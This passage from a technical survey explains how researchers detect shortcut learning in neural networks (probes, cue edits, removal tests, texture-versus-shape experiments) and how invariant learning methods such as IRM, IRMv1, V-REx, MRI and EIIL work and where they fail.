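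A *probe* examines the representation instead of the input. The researcher freezes the network and trains a small classifier to predict the cue from the network's internal features. High accuracy shows that the representation encodes the cue, but the last layer may not use it. In the two-weight example, a classifier with weights (1, 0) receives the cue as its second input and multiplies it by zero, so a probe could predict the cue perfectly even though changing the cue would never change the classifier's prediction.

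A linear probe can have low accuracy even when the representation encodes the cue. For example, it cannot decode a cue encoded as the XOR of two features, although a later nonlinear layer could.

### Changing only the cue

Researchers can directly test whether a model uses a cue by changing only that cue in an input and checking whether the model's output changes. Making these edits by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate them.

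Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use an image generator whose internal settings each control roughly one visible feature, such as glasses or skin colour. They use derivatives to narrow thousands of settings to a shortlist, then change the shortlisted settings one at a time and record how much the classifier's output changes. When they tested a classifier that detects glasses, changing features such as eyebrows or sunlight lowered its confidence and sometimes changed its answer. The settings don't separate features perfectly, so adding glasses can also slightly alter the eyebrows.

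Ravuru and Srivastava do something similar for text, and also search for the cues:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, and a second set of examples has to confirm the association.
3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
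4. The pattern counts as a cue the classifier uses if removing it significantly lowers the predicted probability of the associated label.

On MNLI, the search returned ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and three kinds of word overlap. Edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", even though it multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten. A model therefore does not necessarily use a pattern that correlates strongly with a label in the data.

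The method found no shortcuts in BERT classifiers of film reviews, although 13 of the patterns it tested, all consisting of sentiment words, were strongly associated with the label. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct because sentiment words are relevant to the task. But their edits had to preserve the sentiment, so other words could still convey it. The result may show only that the classifiers did not depend on those particular words. Similarly, edits can fail to reveal that a model uses a spurious cue if a second cue still indicates the same label.

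The edits can also overstate a cue's effect, because removing one pattern often removes others that occur with it. The search can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it misses cues such as topic or style.

### Removing the core feature

If a model still performs well after the core feature is gone, something else in the input must be enough for the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, applied this test to eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They removed all the nouns from inference examples, which often leaves too little for a person to judge. They then measured how much of its above-chance performance each model retained:

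R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

The seven models that answered directly retained 36–70% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset of examples written to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised its examples. They might also have used cues that remain when the nouns are removed, such as a "not" in the hypothesis. To tell these explanations apart, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public pretraining corpus for passages from the examples. The models' accuracy fell about as much on examples whose premise appeared in the corpus as on the rest.

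A stronger test ruled out memorisation as an explanation by using 368 new examples based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Language models that weren't being tested wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and others under instructions to avoid MNLI's known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples (50–75%) than on those written to avoid the cues (37–57%).

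The order reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, removing "not", "never" and other function words. The seven models tested this way retained 42–59% on MNLI-style examples and 62–74% on cue-free ones. Most examples had a single annotator and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, which weakens the comparison, but one would expect this reversal if the cues were in the function words.

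With the sentences intact, every model scored at least 93% on the cue-free examples. So the models could make the inference without the cues, even though the cues helped when the nouns were missing. A removal test shows that the remaining input is enough to produce an answer, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that part when it has the whole input.

Performance that remains after part of the input is removed may not come from a shortcut. On yes/no questions about biomedicine, models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passage, most likely because they had already learned the answers. Damaged inputs can also distort the results by pushing a model towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI examples when their nouns were removed. It retained 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction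 for this bias.

Researchers can remove most of an image's frequencies, the fine and coarse wave patterns that add up to the picture, and test whether a network still recognises its class. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that were enough for this, which they call *frequency shortcuts*. They studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that about 5% of the frequencies was enough for some classes.

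Most of these sets corresponded to textures. They improved performance on new test data that preserved texture and reduced it on sketches, cartoons and other renditions. A model can therefore score well on one kind of unfamiliar data by using the same cue that makes it fail on another.

### Texture or shape?

The best-known claim about texture comes from a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and others. They used style transfer to give the shape of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks, which build up features from small patches of an image, mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture, but the interpretation of the experiment is still changing.

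Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out three problems with the experiment. The transferred textures also carried colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so the images gave the networks more texture than shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

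Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time instead. They cut pictures into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures from 16 categories. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

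| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network. With basic training, its performance fell far more under the 6×6 shuffle than under the loss of texture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced this reliance without changing the architecture.

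The comparison is slightly uneven, though. By the researchers' own measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Still, the same kind of filter greatly reduced the performance of networks trained on aerial and satellite images, so it does remove texture that a network can use.

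In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise how the 2019 test is scored. The test's shape bias score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so a network that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their classes, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of the mixed pictures, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters.

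A new test uses separate pictures for shape and texture, with classes that people and networks can recognise from either one. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. But the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue by itself, which may differ from how it uses the cues when both are present. The general claim that convolutional networks prefer texture now looks doubtful, although Wang and colleagues found that texture is enough to recognise some classes.

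### What a test must show before a shortcut counts as removed

A network retrained to ignore the background in Waterbirds may reach higher worst-group accuracy because it has learned more about birds, while still using the background whenever the bird is hard to see. To show that the shortcut is gone, the researcher has to change the background behind individual birds and find that the network's answers change no more often than after control edits of similar size. The new backgrounds should include kinds that the training did not vary.

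Accuracy on ordinary pictures also has to stay high, because a network that always answers "landbird" ignores the background but can't tell the birds apart. For the same reason, the tests should include both cases where the cue is right and cases where it is wrong. This also applies when the cue is an opinion stated in a prompt. If the researcher removes the birds, the remaining background should no longer predict the network's answer.

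Testing a model on data from new sources can help reveal cues that nobody has named. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, the gap between internal and external performance almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the network had stopped using the hospital to predict pneumonia, but the comparison can't detect a cue that works the same way in all three hospital systems.

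A network can encode a cue, such as the background of an image, without using it to make predictions. But if someone later retrains the last layer on data in which the background correlates with the label, the network can start using the background again, so researchers have to repeat the tests.

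## Learning a rule that holds in every environment

When Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates at two hospitals, they changed how strongly the hospital predicted the label, but not what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. Training across environments tries to keep the relations that are the same in every environment and discard those that vary.

### Invariant causal prediction

The idea comes from causal statistics. Suppose a researcher measures a target Y and several other variables under different conditions. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes should stay the same across those conditions, provided that nothing has interfered with Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, run this reasoning backwards, by searching for sets of variables that have this property.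 For linear models, the method works as follows:

1. Take a subset of the variables and regress Y on it in each environment.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the errors left over) are the same in every environment. Keep the subset unless the test rejects this.
3. Repeat for every subset, including the empty one, and report only the variables that appear in all the subsets kept.

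If the test has a significance level of 5%, the set of true causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever it passes, the last step ensures that every reported variable belongs to it, so the chance of reporting a false cause is at most 5%. But the method may report very little. With only one environment, the empty set passes, so the method reports nothing. Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find all the causes in a linear Gaussian model if, for example, for each variable other than Y, something changes that variable alone in some environment.

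In one of their examples, the activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in experiments that disabled other genes than in ordinary samples, which rules out the empty set. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W. The method will therefore report YPL273W unless some subset without that gene also passes, in which case it will report nothing.

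Searching every subset is impractical for images. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have about 10²³⁶. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that even deciding whether two environments share a non-trivial invariant subset is NP-hard for linear models. No efficient algorithm can therefore handle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

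Pixels are also the wrong variables to select from. No fixed subset of them corresponds to a bird, because the bird can be anywhere in the picture, so a network has to compute the stable feature from the pixels rather than select it from a list.

### A regression with two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce their alternative with a small regression problem:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
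Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. X₁, the core feature, causes Y, and Y causes X₂, the spurious cue. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table shows the best weights and the mean squared error in each.

| Inputs used | Weights, σ² = 10 | Weights, σ² = 20 | Error, σ² = 10 | Error, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
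| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.91 | 0.95 |

X₂ gets most of the weight because it differs from Y only by noise with variance 1, whereas X₁ differs from Y by noise with variance 10 or 20. But the best weight for X₂ depends on σ², so it changes between environments. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments.

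Ordinary training (ERM) on equal amounts of data from both environments gives weights of (0.06, 0.94) and an average error of 0.94. The stable rule's average error on the same data is 15, which is 16 times as high. But the pooled rule learned by ERM fails when conditions change. If σ² drops to 0.1, its error is 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the stable rule. If something fixes X₂ at a million, the pooled rule predicts a Y of roughly 940,000.

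Another method is to minimise the larger of the two environments' errors. In this example, the σ² = 20 environment has the larger error for almost any choice of weights, so the method learns the best weights for that environment, (0.05, 0.95). Subtracting a baseline from each environment's error would keep the noisier one from dominating, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the result still corresponds to minimising a weighted average of the errors. Minimising any weighted average of these two errors gives X₂ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95.

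Invariant causal prediction fails here too. The residuals from the regression on X₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects even the correct subset. Looking for features with the same distribution in both environments would not help either, because the distribution of X₁ changes.

### Invariant risk minimisation

What stays fixed in the example is the best way to use X₁. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation with this property. Let Φ be the representation and w the last layer, so that the prediction for input x is w(Φ(x)), and let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e. The combination w∘Φ is an *invariant predictor* if w is optimal on top of Φ in every environment at once. IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total error:

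minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to w ∈ argmin_v Rᵉ(v∘Φ) for every training environment e

The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means finding the best last layer in each environment. In the regression example, a representation that keeps both inputs fails the constraint because the best last layer differs between environments. A representation that keeps only X₁ satisfies it. One that discards both inputs also satisfies it, but its errors are 20 and 40, so the first line of the objective rules it out.

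*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) restates the constraint, for cross-entropy loss and an unrestricted last layer, as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X). This means that the label Y is independent of the environment E given the representation Φ(X).

### From the ideal objective to IRMv1

Solving the two-level problem exactly is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues simplify it in four steps to get an objective they call IRMv1.

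1. **Replace the constraint with a penalty.** The objective becomes the total error plus λ times a measure of how far w is from optimal in each environment. A larger λ puts more emphasis on invariance.

2. **Measure the gradient, not the distance.** An obvious measure is the distance between w and the best last layer for that environment, but it behaves badly. Suppose the representation is (x₁, c·x₂) and w is (1, 0), so c controls how much of the cue remains. As c approaches 0, the best last layer compensates with an ever larger second weight, about 0.91/c when σ² = 10. The distance therefore grows without limit as c gets closer to the right answer, then suddenly drops to zero at c = 0. The gradient of the error with respect to w avoids this. Its squared size is proportional to 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other, so it falls smoothly to zero.

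3. **Fix w.** If training can adjust both parts of the network, it can shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor. The predictions stay the same, but the penalty falls towards zero. Since Φ can absorb any change in w, fixing w closes this loophole without ruling out any invariant predictor.

4. **Make w a single number, 1.0.** For linear models with a convex loss, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a vector of weights v gives an invariant predictor exactly when v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment. This is the derivative of the error when one multiplies all the predictions by a number close to 1, so a one-number last layer is enough to check it. The same derivative exists for cross-entropy and other losses.

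Φ is now the whole network, and w is a "dummy" classifier that multiplies its output by 1. The final objective is

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.0

The penalty is zero if no rescaling of the network's outputs would lower the error in any environment. For the pooled rule in the regression example, the derivative is about +0.59 when σ² = 10 and −0.59 when σ² = 20. Slightly smaller predictions would lower the error in the first environment, and slightly larger ones would lower it in the second, so the penalty is above zero. Only two linear rules have zero penalty: the stable rule (1, 0) and the rule (0, 0), which always predicts zero and has a much higher error.

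The penalty has to be strong to have this effect. The stable rule's errors add up to 30 and the pooled rule's to 1.9, so the stable rule has the lower total only when λ exceeds about 41. In sample code for a version of this problem, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the error by 0.00001 and leave the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to a λ of 100,000. The objective is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

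For nonlinear networks, the fourth step weakens the requirement. A network could get the relation between its output and the label wrong in ways that rescaling wouldn't fix, and IRMv1 would not penalise this. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each environment its own classifier instead of fixing w, and averages the classifiers' outputs. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to lower the error in its own environment. When no such adjustment lowers the error, the average must be optimal for every environment, because changing any one classifier can produce any average. Ahuja and colleagues prove that these stable points are exactly the invariant predictors, for nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. They report accuracy similar to or better than IRMv1's, with much less variation between runs.

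### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test IRM on a neural network. They made each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label. The digit therefore predicts the final label correctly only 75% of the time.
3. Colour the digit red or green to match the final label, but use the wrong colour with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

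Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, but it is usually wrong in the test environment. Unlike the cue in Waterbirds, colour adds information about the label. For new data like the training data, the most accurate rule is to follow the colour and ignore the digit.

IRMv1 can penalise reliance on the colour because the colour's accuracy varies between environments. A network that follows the colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment, where the colour is right 80% of the time, and underconfident in the second, where it is right 90% of the time. Scaling the network's outputs down would help in the first environment, and scaling them up would help in the second. A network that follows the digit with 75% confidence has the right confidence in both environments and incurs no penalty.

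The table compares the trained networks with two calculated benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Follows only the colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Follows only the digit (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

ERM behaves much like the colour rule. Its training accuracy is above 85%, so it must also have memorised some examples. IRM greatly reduces the reliance on colour but probably doesn't remove it. A network that ignored colour should score about the same in all environments, as the greyscale network does. The IRM network scores four points lower when the colours are reversed. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that its outputs, especially the most extreme ones, did not mean quite the same thing in every environment. They suspect there were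 too few examples at the extremes to estimate the difference.

Ignoring a cue lowers accuracy if the cue still predicts the label at test time. If the test colours had followed the training pattern, the colour rule would have been ten percentage points more accurate than the best digit rule.

### Risk extrapolation

The main variant of IRM compares errors across environments instead of optimal last layers. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) assumes that conditions will change in the same direction as they do between training environments, but possibly by much more. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has an error rate of 10% in one training environment and 20% in the other. Extending that trend to the test environment gives 90%. The digit rule has an error rate of 25% in both training environments, so the same extrapolation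 leaves it at 25%.

Their simplest method, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the errors:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ + β Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

Here m is the number of training environments. With β = 0 this is essentially ordinary training, while a very large β prioritizes making the errors equal. V-REx may therefore raise the error in the easiest environment, which can make the model appear to be getting worse during training.

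On Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 71.5% in training and 68.7% at test, slightly above IRM. Krueger and colleagues used the same settings as the IRM experiment, and they mark results in the comparison as tuned on the test set. The tuning matters because ERM has by far the higher training accuracy, so someone choosing between the methods by training accuracy would pick ERM.

Equal errors are a good sign of a stable rule only if the task is equally hard in every environment. In the regression example, the task is harder in one environment than the other, so the stable rule has errors of 10 and 20, and V-REx penalises this difference heavily. The only linear rule with equal errors is to predict that Y equals X₂, which has an error of 1 in both environments, so a strong V-REx penalty would push the model to rely entirely on the cue. Krueger and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and found that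 V-REx did poorly, and IRM well, when the noise in Y varied between environments. V-REx did better than IRM on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits, classes or shades also varied.

Strengthening the penalty affects V-REx and IRM differently. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) analysed a small model that they could solve mathematically. In this model, V-REx gradually reduces the reliance on a shortcut as the penalty grows, but some reliance remains at any finite strength. With IRM, the reliance may not fall steadily, and it can drop sharply when the penalty is very strong. The researchers found broadly similar patterns in small neural networks.

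### What the linear theorem guarantees

A predictor that is invariant in the training environments need not be invariant elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it is for linear models, under three assumptions:

- The label is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ contains the core features and the weights γ are the same in every environment. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁.
- The input X is a linear mixture of Z₁ and some other features Z₂, and a linear map can recover Z₁ from X. Z₂ may be correlated with Z₁ and ε in any way, and the correlations may vary between environments.
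- There are more than d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of Φ, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. The environments must also be in *linear general position*, which roughly means that each one adds a constraint that the others do not already imply.

If Φ has rank r and satisfies the IRM constraint in the training environments, the resulting predictor is invariant in every environment that meets the first two assumptions. It uses only Z₁, with the correct weights γ.

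The proof counts dimensions. If the predictor differed from γ·Z₁, the constraint would produce one vector per environment that Φ must map to zero. A representation of rank r maps only d − r dimensions to zero, but general position means the vectors span more than that, which is a contradiction.

With ten inputs, the theorem requires at least 20 environments if Φ keeps one feature and at least eight if it keeps five. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. The formula gives four environments for the regression example, but two are enough to single out the stable rule. In a larger version with 20 inputs, Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRMv1 on only three environments, and it recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction.

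The theorem requires neither Gaussian data nor a known causal graph, and unlike invariant causal prediction, it allows the core features to be mixed into the inputs. General position holds for almost any set of environments whose input covariances vary freely. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a constraint that holds exactly. IRMv1 with a finite λ satisfies the constraint only approximately, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a solution.

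It also does not cover nonlinear networks. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate a similar condition for them but could not, so IRM's success on Colored MNIST with two environments is purely experimental. Lopez-Paz, who helped develop IRM, has since conceded that the experimental evidence for preferring it to ERM was limited.

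## Where training across environments fails

### Too few environments

With too few training environments, a combination of spurious cues can look as stable as a core feature. Suppose a network is trained to recognise cows in photographs from two countries. Grass and sunshine are spurious cues, each measured by a number with a variance of 1. In the first country, grass and sunshine average 2 and 1 in cow pictures and −2 and −1 in other pictures. In the second country, they average 1 and 2 in cow pictures and −1 and −2 in other pictures. Each cue's link to the label differs between the countries, but their sum has the same link in both, averaging 3 for cow pictures and −3 for other pictures. A representation that keeps the sum therefore satisfies the IRM constraint.

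The example can also include the animal's shape, a core feature that averages 1 for cows and −1 for other animals, also with a variance of 1. If half the pictures show cows, a rule based on shape alone is right 84% of the time. The best rule based on shape and the sum is right 99% of the time in both countries, so it scores better under IRM's objective. In a third country where the averages for grass and sunshine have the opposite signs, that rule is right only 7% of the time.

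Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their model, the label determines the averages of core and spurious features, and only the spurious ones change between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the spurious ones only when there are more environments than spurious dimensions. The cow example has two spurious dimensions, so a third training country would rule out the sum, unless its averages lay on a straight line with those of the other two.

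This threshold is lower than the one in the theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues. With five core and five spurious dimensions, six environments are enough instead of eight. But Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with fewer environments than the threshold, IRM fails even with unlimited data. Photographs probably have far more spurious dimensions than any dataset has environments, and nobody knows how to count those dimensions.

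### Predictors that are invariant only in training

More environments help in the linear case because each one rules out some of the remaining solutions. A nonlinear network can avoid this by using different rules for different inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a predictor:

1. Draw balls around the average spurious features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all the training examples.
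2. Inside the balls, use only the core features.
3. Outside them, use the same rule as ERM, spurious features included.

The IRM penalty is close to zero, because the predictor is invariant on nearly all the training data. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, fewer than one training example in ten trillion can fall outside the balls, even when the balls are small enough to leave room for quite different environments. In an environment whose averages are far from those in training, almost every input falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, it gets at least about 97.5% of examples wrong.

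The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. In Colored MNIST, no such predictor can be based on colour, because there are only two colours and both training environments contain both. This may be partly why IRM worked there.

A simpler way to avoid the penalty is to identify the environment. For example, a network could detect only which hospital an X-ray came from and predict that hospital's pneumonia rate. Each prediction would occur in only one environment, so it could not be compared across environments. The average prediction would also be correct in both, so rescaling the outputs would not reduce the loss and the IRMv1 penalty would be zero. IRM therefore does not penalise the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found.

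Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on a version of Colored MNIST with three colours. One label made up 90% of the first training environment and 10% of the second, and the colours helped to distinguish the environments. The digit correctly predicted the label 75% of the time. IRM's test accuracy dropped sharply once the most common colour for each label in each environment appeared in more than 75% of the examples with that label. Balancing the labels within each environment did not fix this. Guo and colleagues got much better results by adding a second penalty, which pushes examples of the same class to have overlapping representations across environments.

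### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling a network's outputs would lower the error. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show how much this simplification can matter, using a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. One bit represents the digit and the other the colour, and the label is +1 or −1. The digit bit differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit differs from it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

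The table shows the rules that minimise each objective with unlimited data. Each rule predicts a number whose sign follows the digit, and the first two columns give the number's size. The loss is half the squared error. "IRM, rescaling only" is IRMv1 with an infinitely strong penalty.

| Rule | Digit and colour agree | Digit and colour disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
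| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, rescaling only | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

The full constraint gives a rule that ignores colour, but the rescaling test gives one that depends on colour even more than ERM does. In both training environments, this second rule is overconfident when digit and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. Shrinking all the predictions would reduce the overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence. These two effects cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero.

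Strengthening the penalty makes the problem worse because it moves the solution from the ERM rule towards the rescaling rule. Adding more environments of the same kind does not help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. Every rule in the table except the last is still right 90% of the time in every environment, because its sign always follows the digit. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would therefore miss the failure, which is in the confidence of the predictions.

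The effect was weaker with real networks and digit images. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On a version with the error rates from the two-bit example, the two methods did about equally well, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse.

Even the full constraint can lead to a poor choice when more than one rule satisfies it. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a stable relation to the label, but no invariant rule can use both. The first feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second gives a loss between about 0.455 and 0.50, depending on how often it is zero, a value that carries no information about the label. If the second feature is rarely zero in each training environment, IRM chooses it, even though the first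 has a lower worst-case loss.

Exact invariance is also fragile in finite samples. Kamath and colleagues used three training environments where the digit mispredicts the label 25% of the time and colour mispredicts it 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Both versions of IRM find the digit-based rule. When the researchers changed these rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might, the best rule that passed the rescaling test predicted zero for every input. A moderate penalty tolerates some noise, but there is no established way to choose its strength.

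### Comparing predictions for each label

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) traces the failure of IRMv1 to the way it compares environments. IRM compares each environment with a common standard instead of comparing environments directly. The standard is that the average label among examples with a given prediction should match that prediction. With squared error, the rescaling test reduces this to E[oy] = E[o²] in each environment, where o is the prediction and y the label. E[o²] can differ between environments, so it no longer provides a common standard.

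MRI, a proposed alternative to IRM, requires the average prediction for a given label to be the same in every environment. IRM instead requires the average label for a given prediction to be the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E[oy], the average product of prediction and label, be equal across environments.

In the two-bit example, let a be the size of the prediction when digit and colour agree and b its size when they disagree. E[oy] is 0.70a + 0.10b in the first training environment and 0.65a + 0.15b in the second. The two values are equal only if a = b, meaning the rule ignores colour. This condition is linear, so it avoids the false solutions that the quadratic condition in IRMv1 allows.

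Huh and Baidya tested IRMv1 and MRI-v1 on images made of a coarse wave, whose direction was the core feature, and a fine wave, whose direction was the spurious cue. ERM scored 50% on test data, IRMv1 77% and MRI-v1 86%, the same as ordinary training on data without the spurious correlation. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 scored 66% and MRI-v1 65%, though MRI-v1 had the lower test loss.

The IRMv1 scores depended heavily on the optimiser, which kept a running total of how far the constraint was from being met and corrected for it. With an ordinary penalty instead, IRMv1 scored 52% on the waves and 23% on Colored MNIST, often because the networks gave the same output for every input. MRI-v1 scored 85% and 63% with the same kind of penalty.

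MRI makes a stronger assumption than IRM, that the frequency of each label and the distribution of the core features are the same in every environment. It would not suit the original hospital data, where pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. For linear problems, MRI-v1 still needs more environments than spurious dimensions. Neither method clearly improved on ERM on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures or on VLCS, a benchmark that combines four photograph collections. Huh and Baidya suggest that the environments in these datasets overlap too little.

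### Missing environment labels

Many datasets do not record which environment an example came from. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposes a method, EIIL, that infers environments from the mistakes of an ordinary model:

1. Train a reference model with ERM.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Keep the reference model fixed and adjust the probabilities to make its invariance penalty as large as possible.
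3. Train a new model with IRM or a similar method on the inferred environments.

In Colored MNIST, if the reference model follows colour, the penalty is largest when one environment contains the examples whose colour matches the label and the other contains the rest. Colour then always predicts the label correctly in the first environment and never in the second, while the digit does so 75% of the time in both. The contrast is much stronger than in the original split, where colour was usually right in both environments. In a synthetic regression problem, IRM did better with inferred environments than with those the researchers had built.

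*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) also proposes this approach for fairness problems where the data do not record people's demographic groups.

The inferred environments are useful only when the reference model relies on the spurious cue, which here is colour. The experiments in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* confirm this. If the reference model follows the digit instead, step 2 separates the examples whose digit matches the label from those whose digit does not. The digit then looks unstable and colour looks stable, so IRM trains the model to rely on colour.

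Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that invariant features cannot be learned from data without environment labels unless one adds assumptions or further information. This is because two causal models can produce the same training data even though a different feature is stable in each.

In Colored MNIST, when the two training environments are pooled, the digit is right 75% of the time, colour is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The pooled data would be the same if colour were right 85% of the time in both environments and the digit were right 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other, but colour would then be the stable feature. EIIL uses only the pooled data, so it would give the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

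Lin and colleagues propose using additional information about each example, such as the time or place of a camera-trap picture, to learn the environments. This information helps only if the spurious correlation varies with it.

### How ordinary training compares on benchmarks

Invariance methods have also struggled to beat ERM on real images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that earlier comparisons were unreliable because they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. The paper introduced DomainBed, a common testbed of seven datasets, each divided into several environments, and used it to compare nine methods under three rules for *model selection*, which means choosing which trained network and settings to use. Carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods on all seven datasets.

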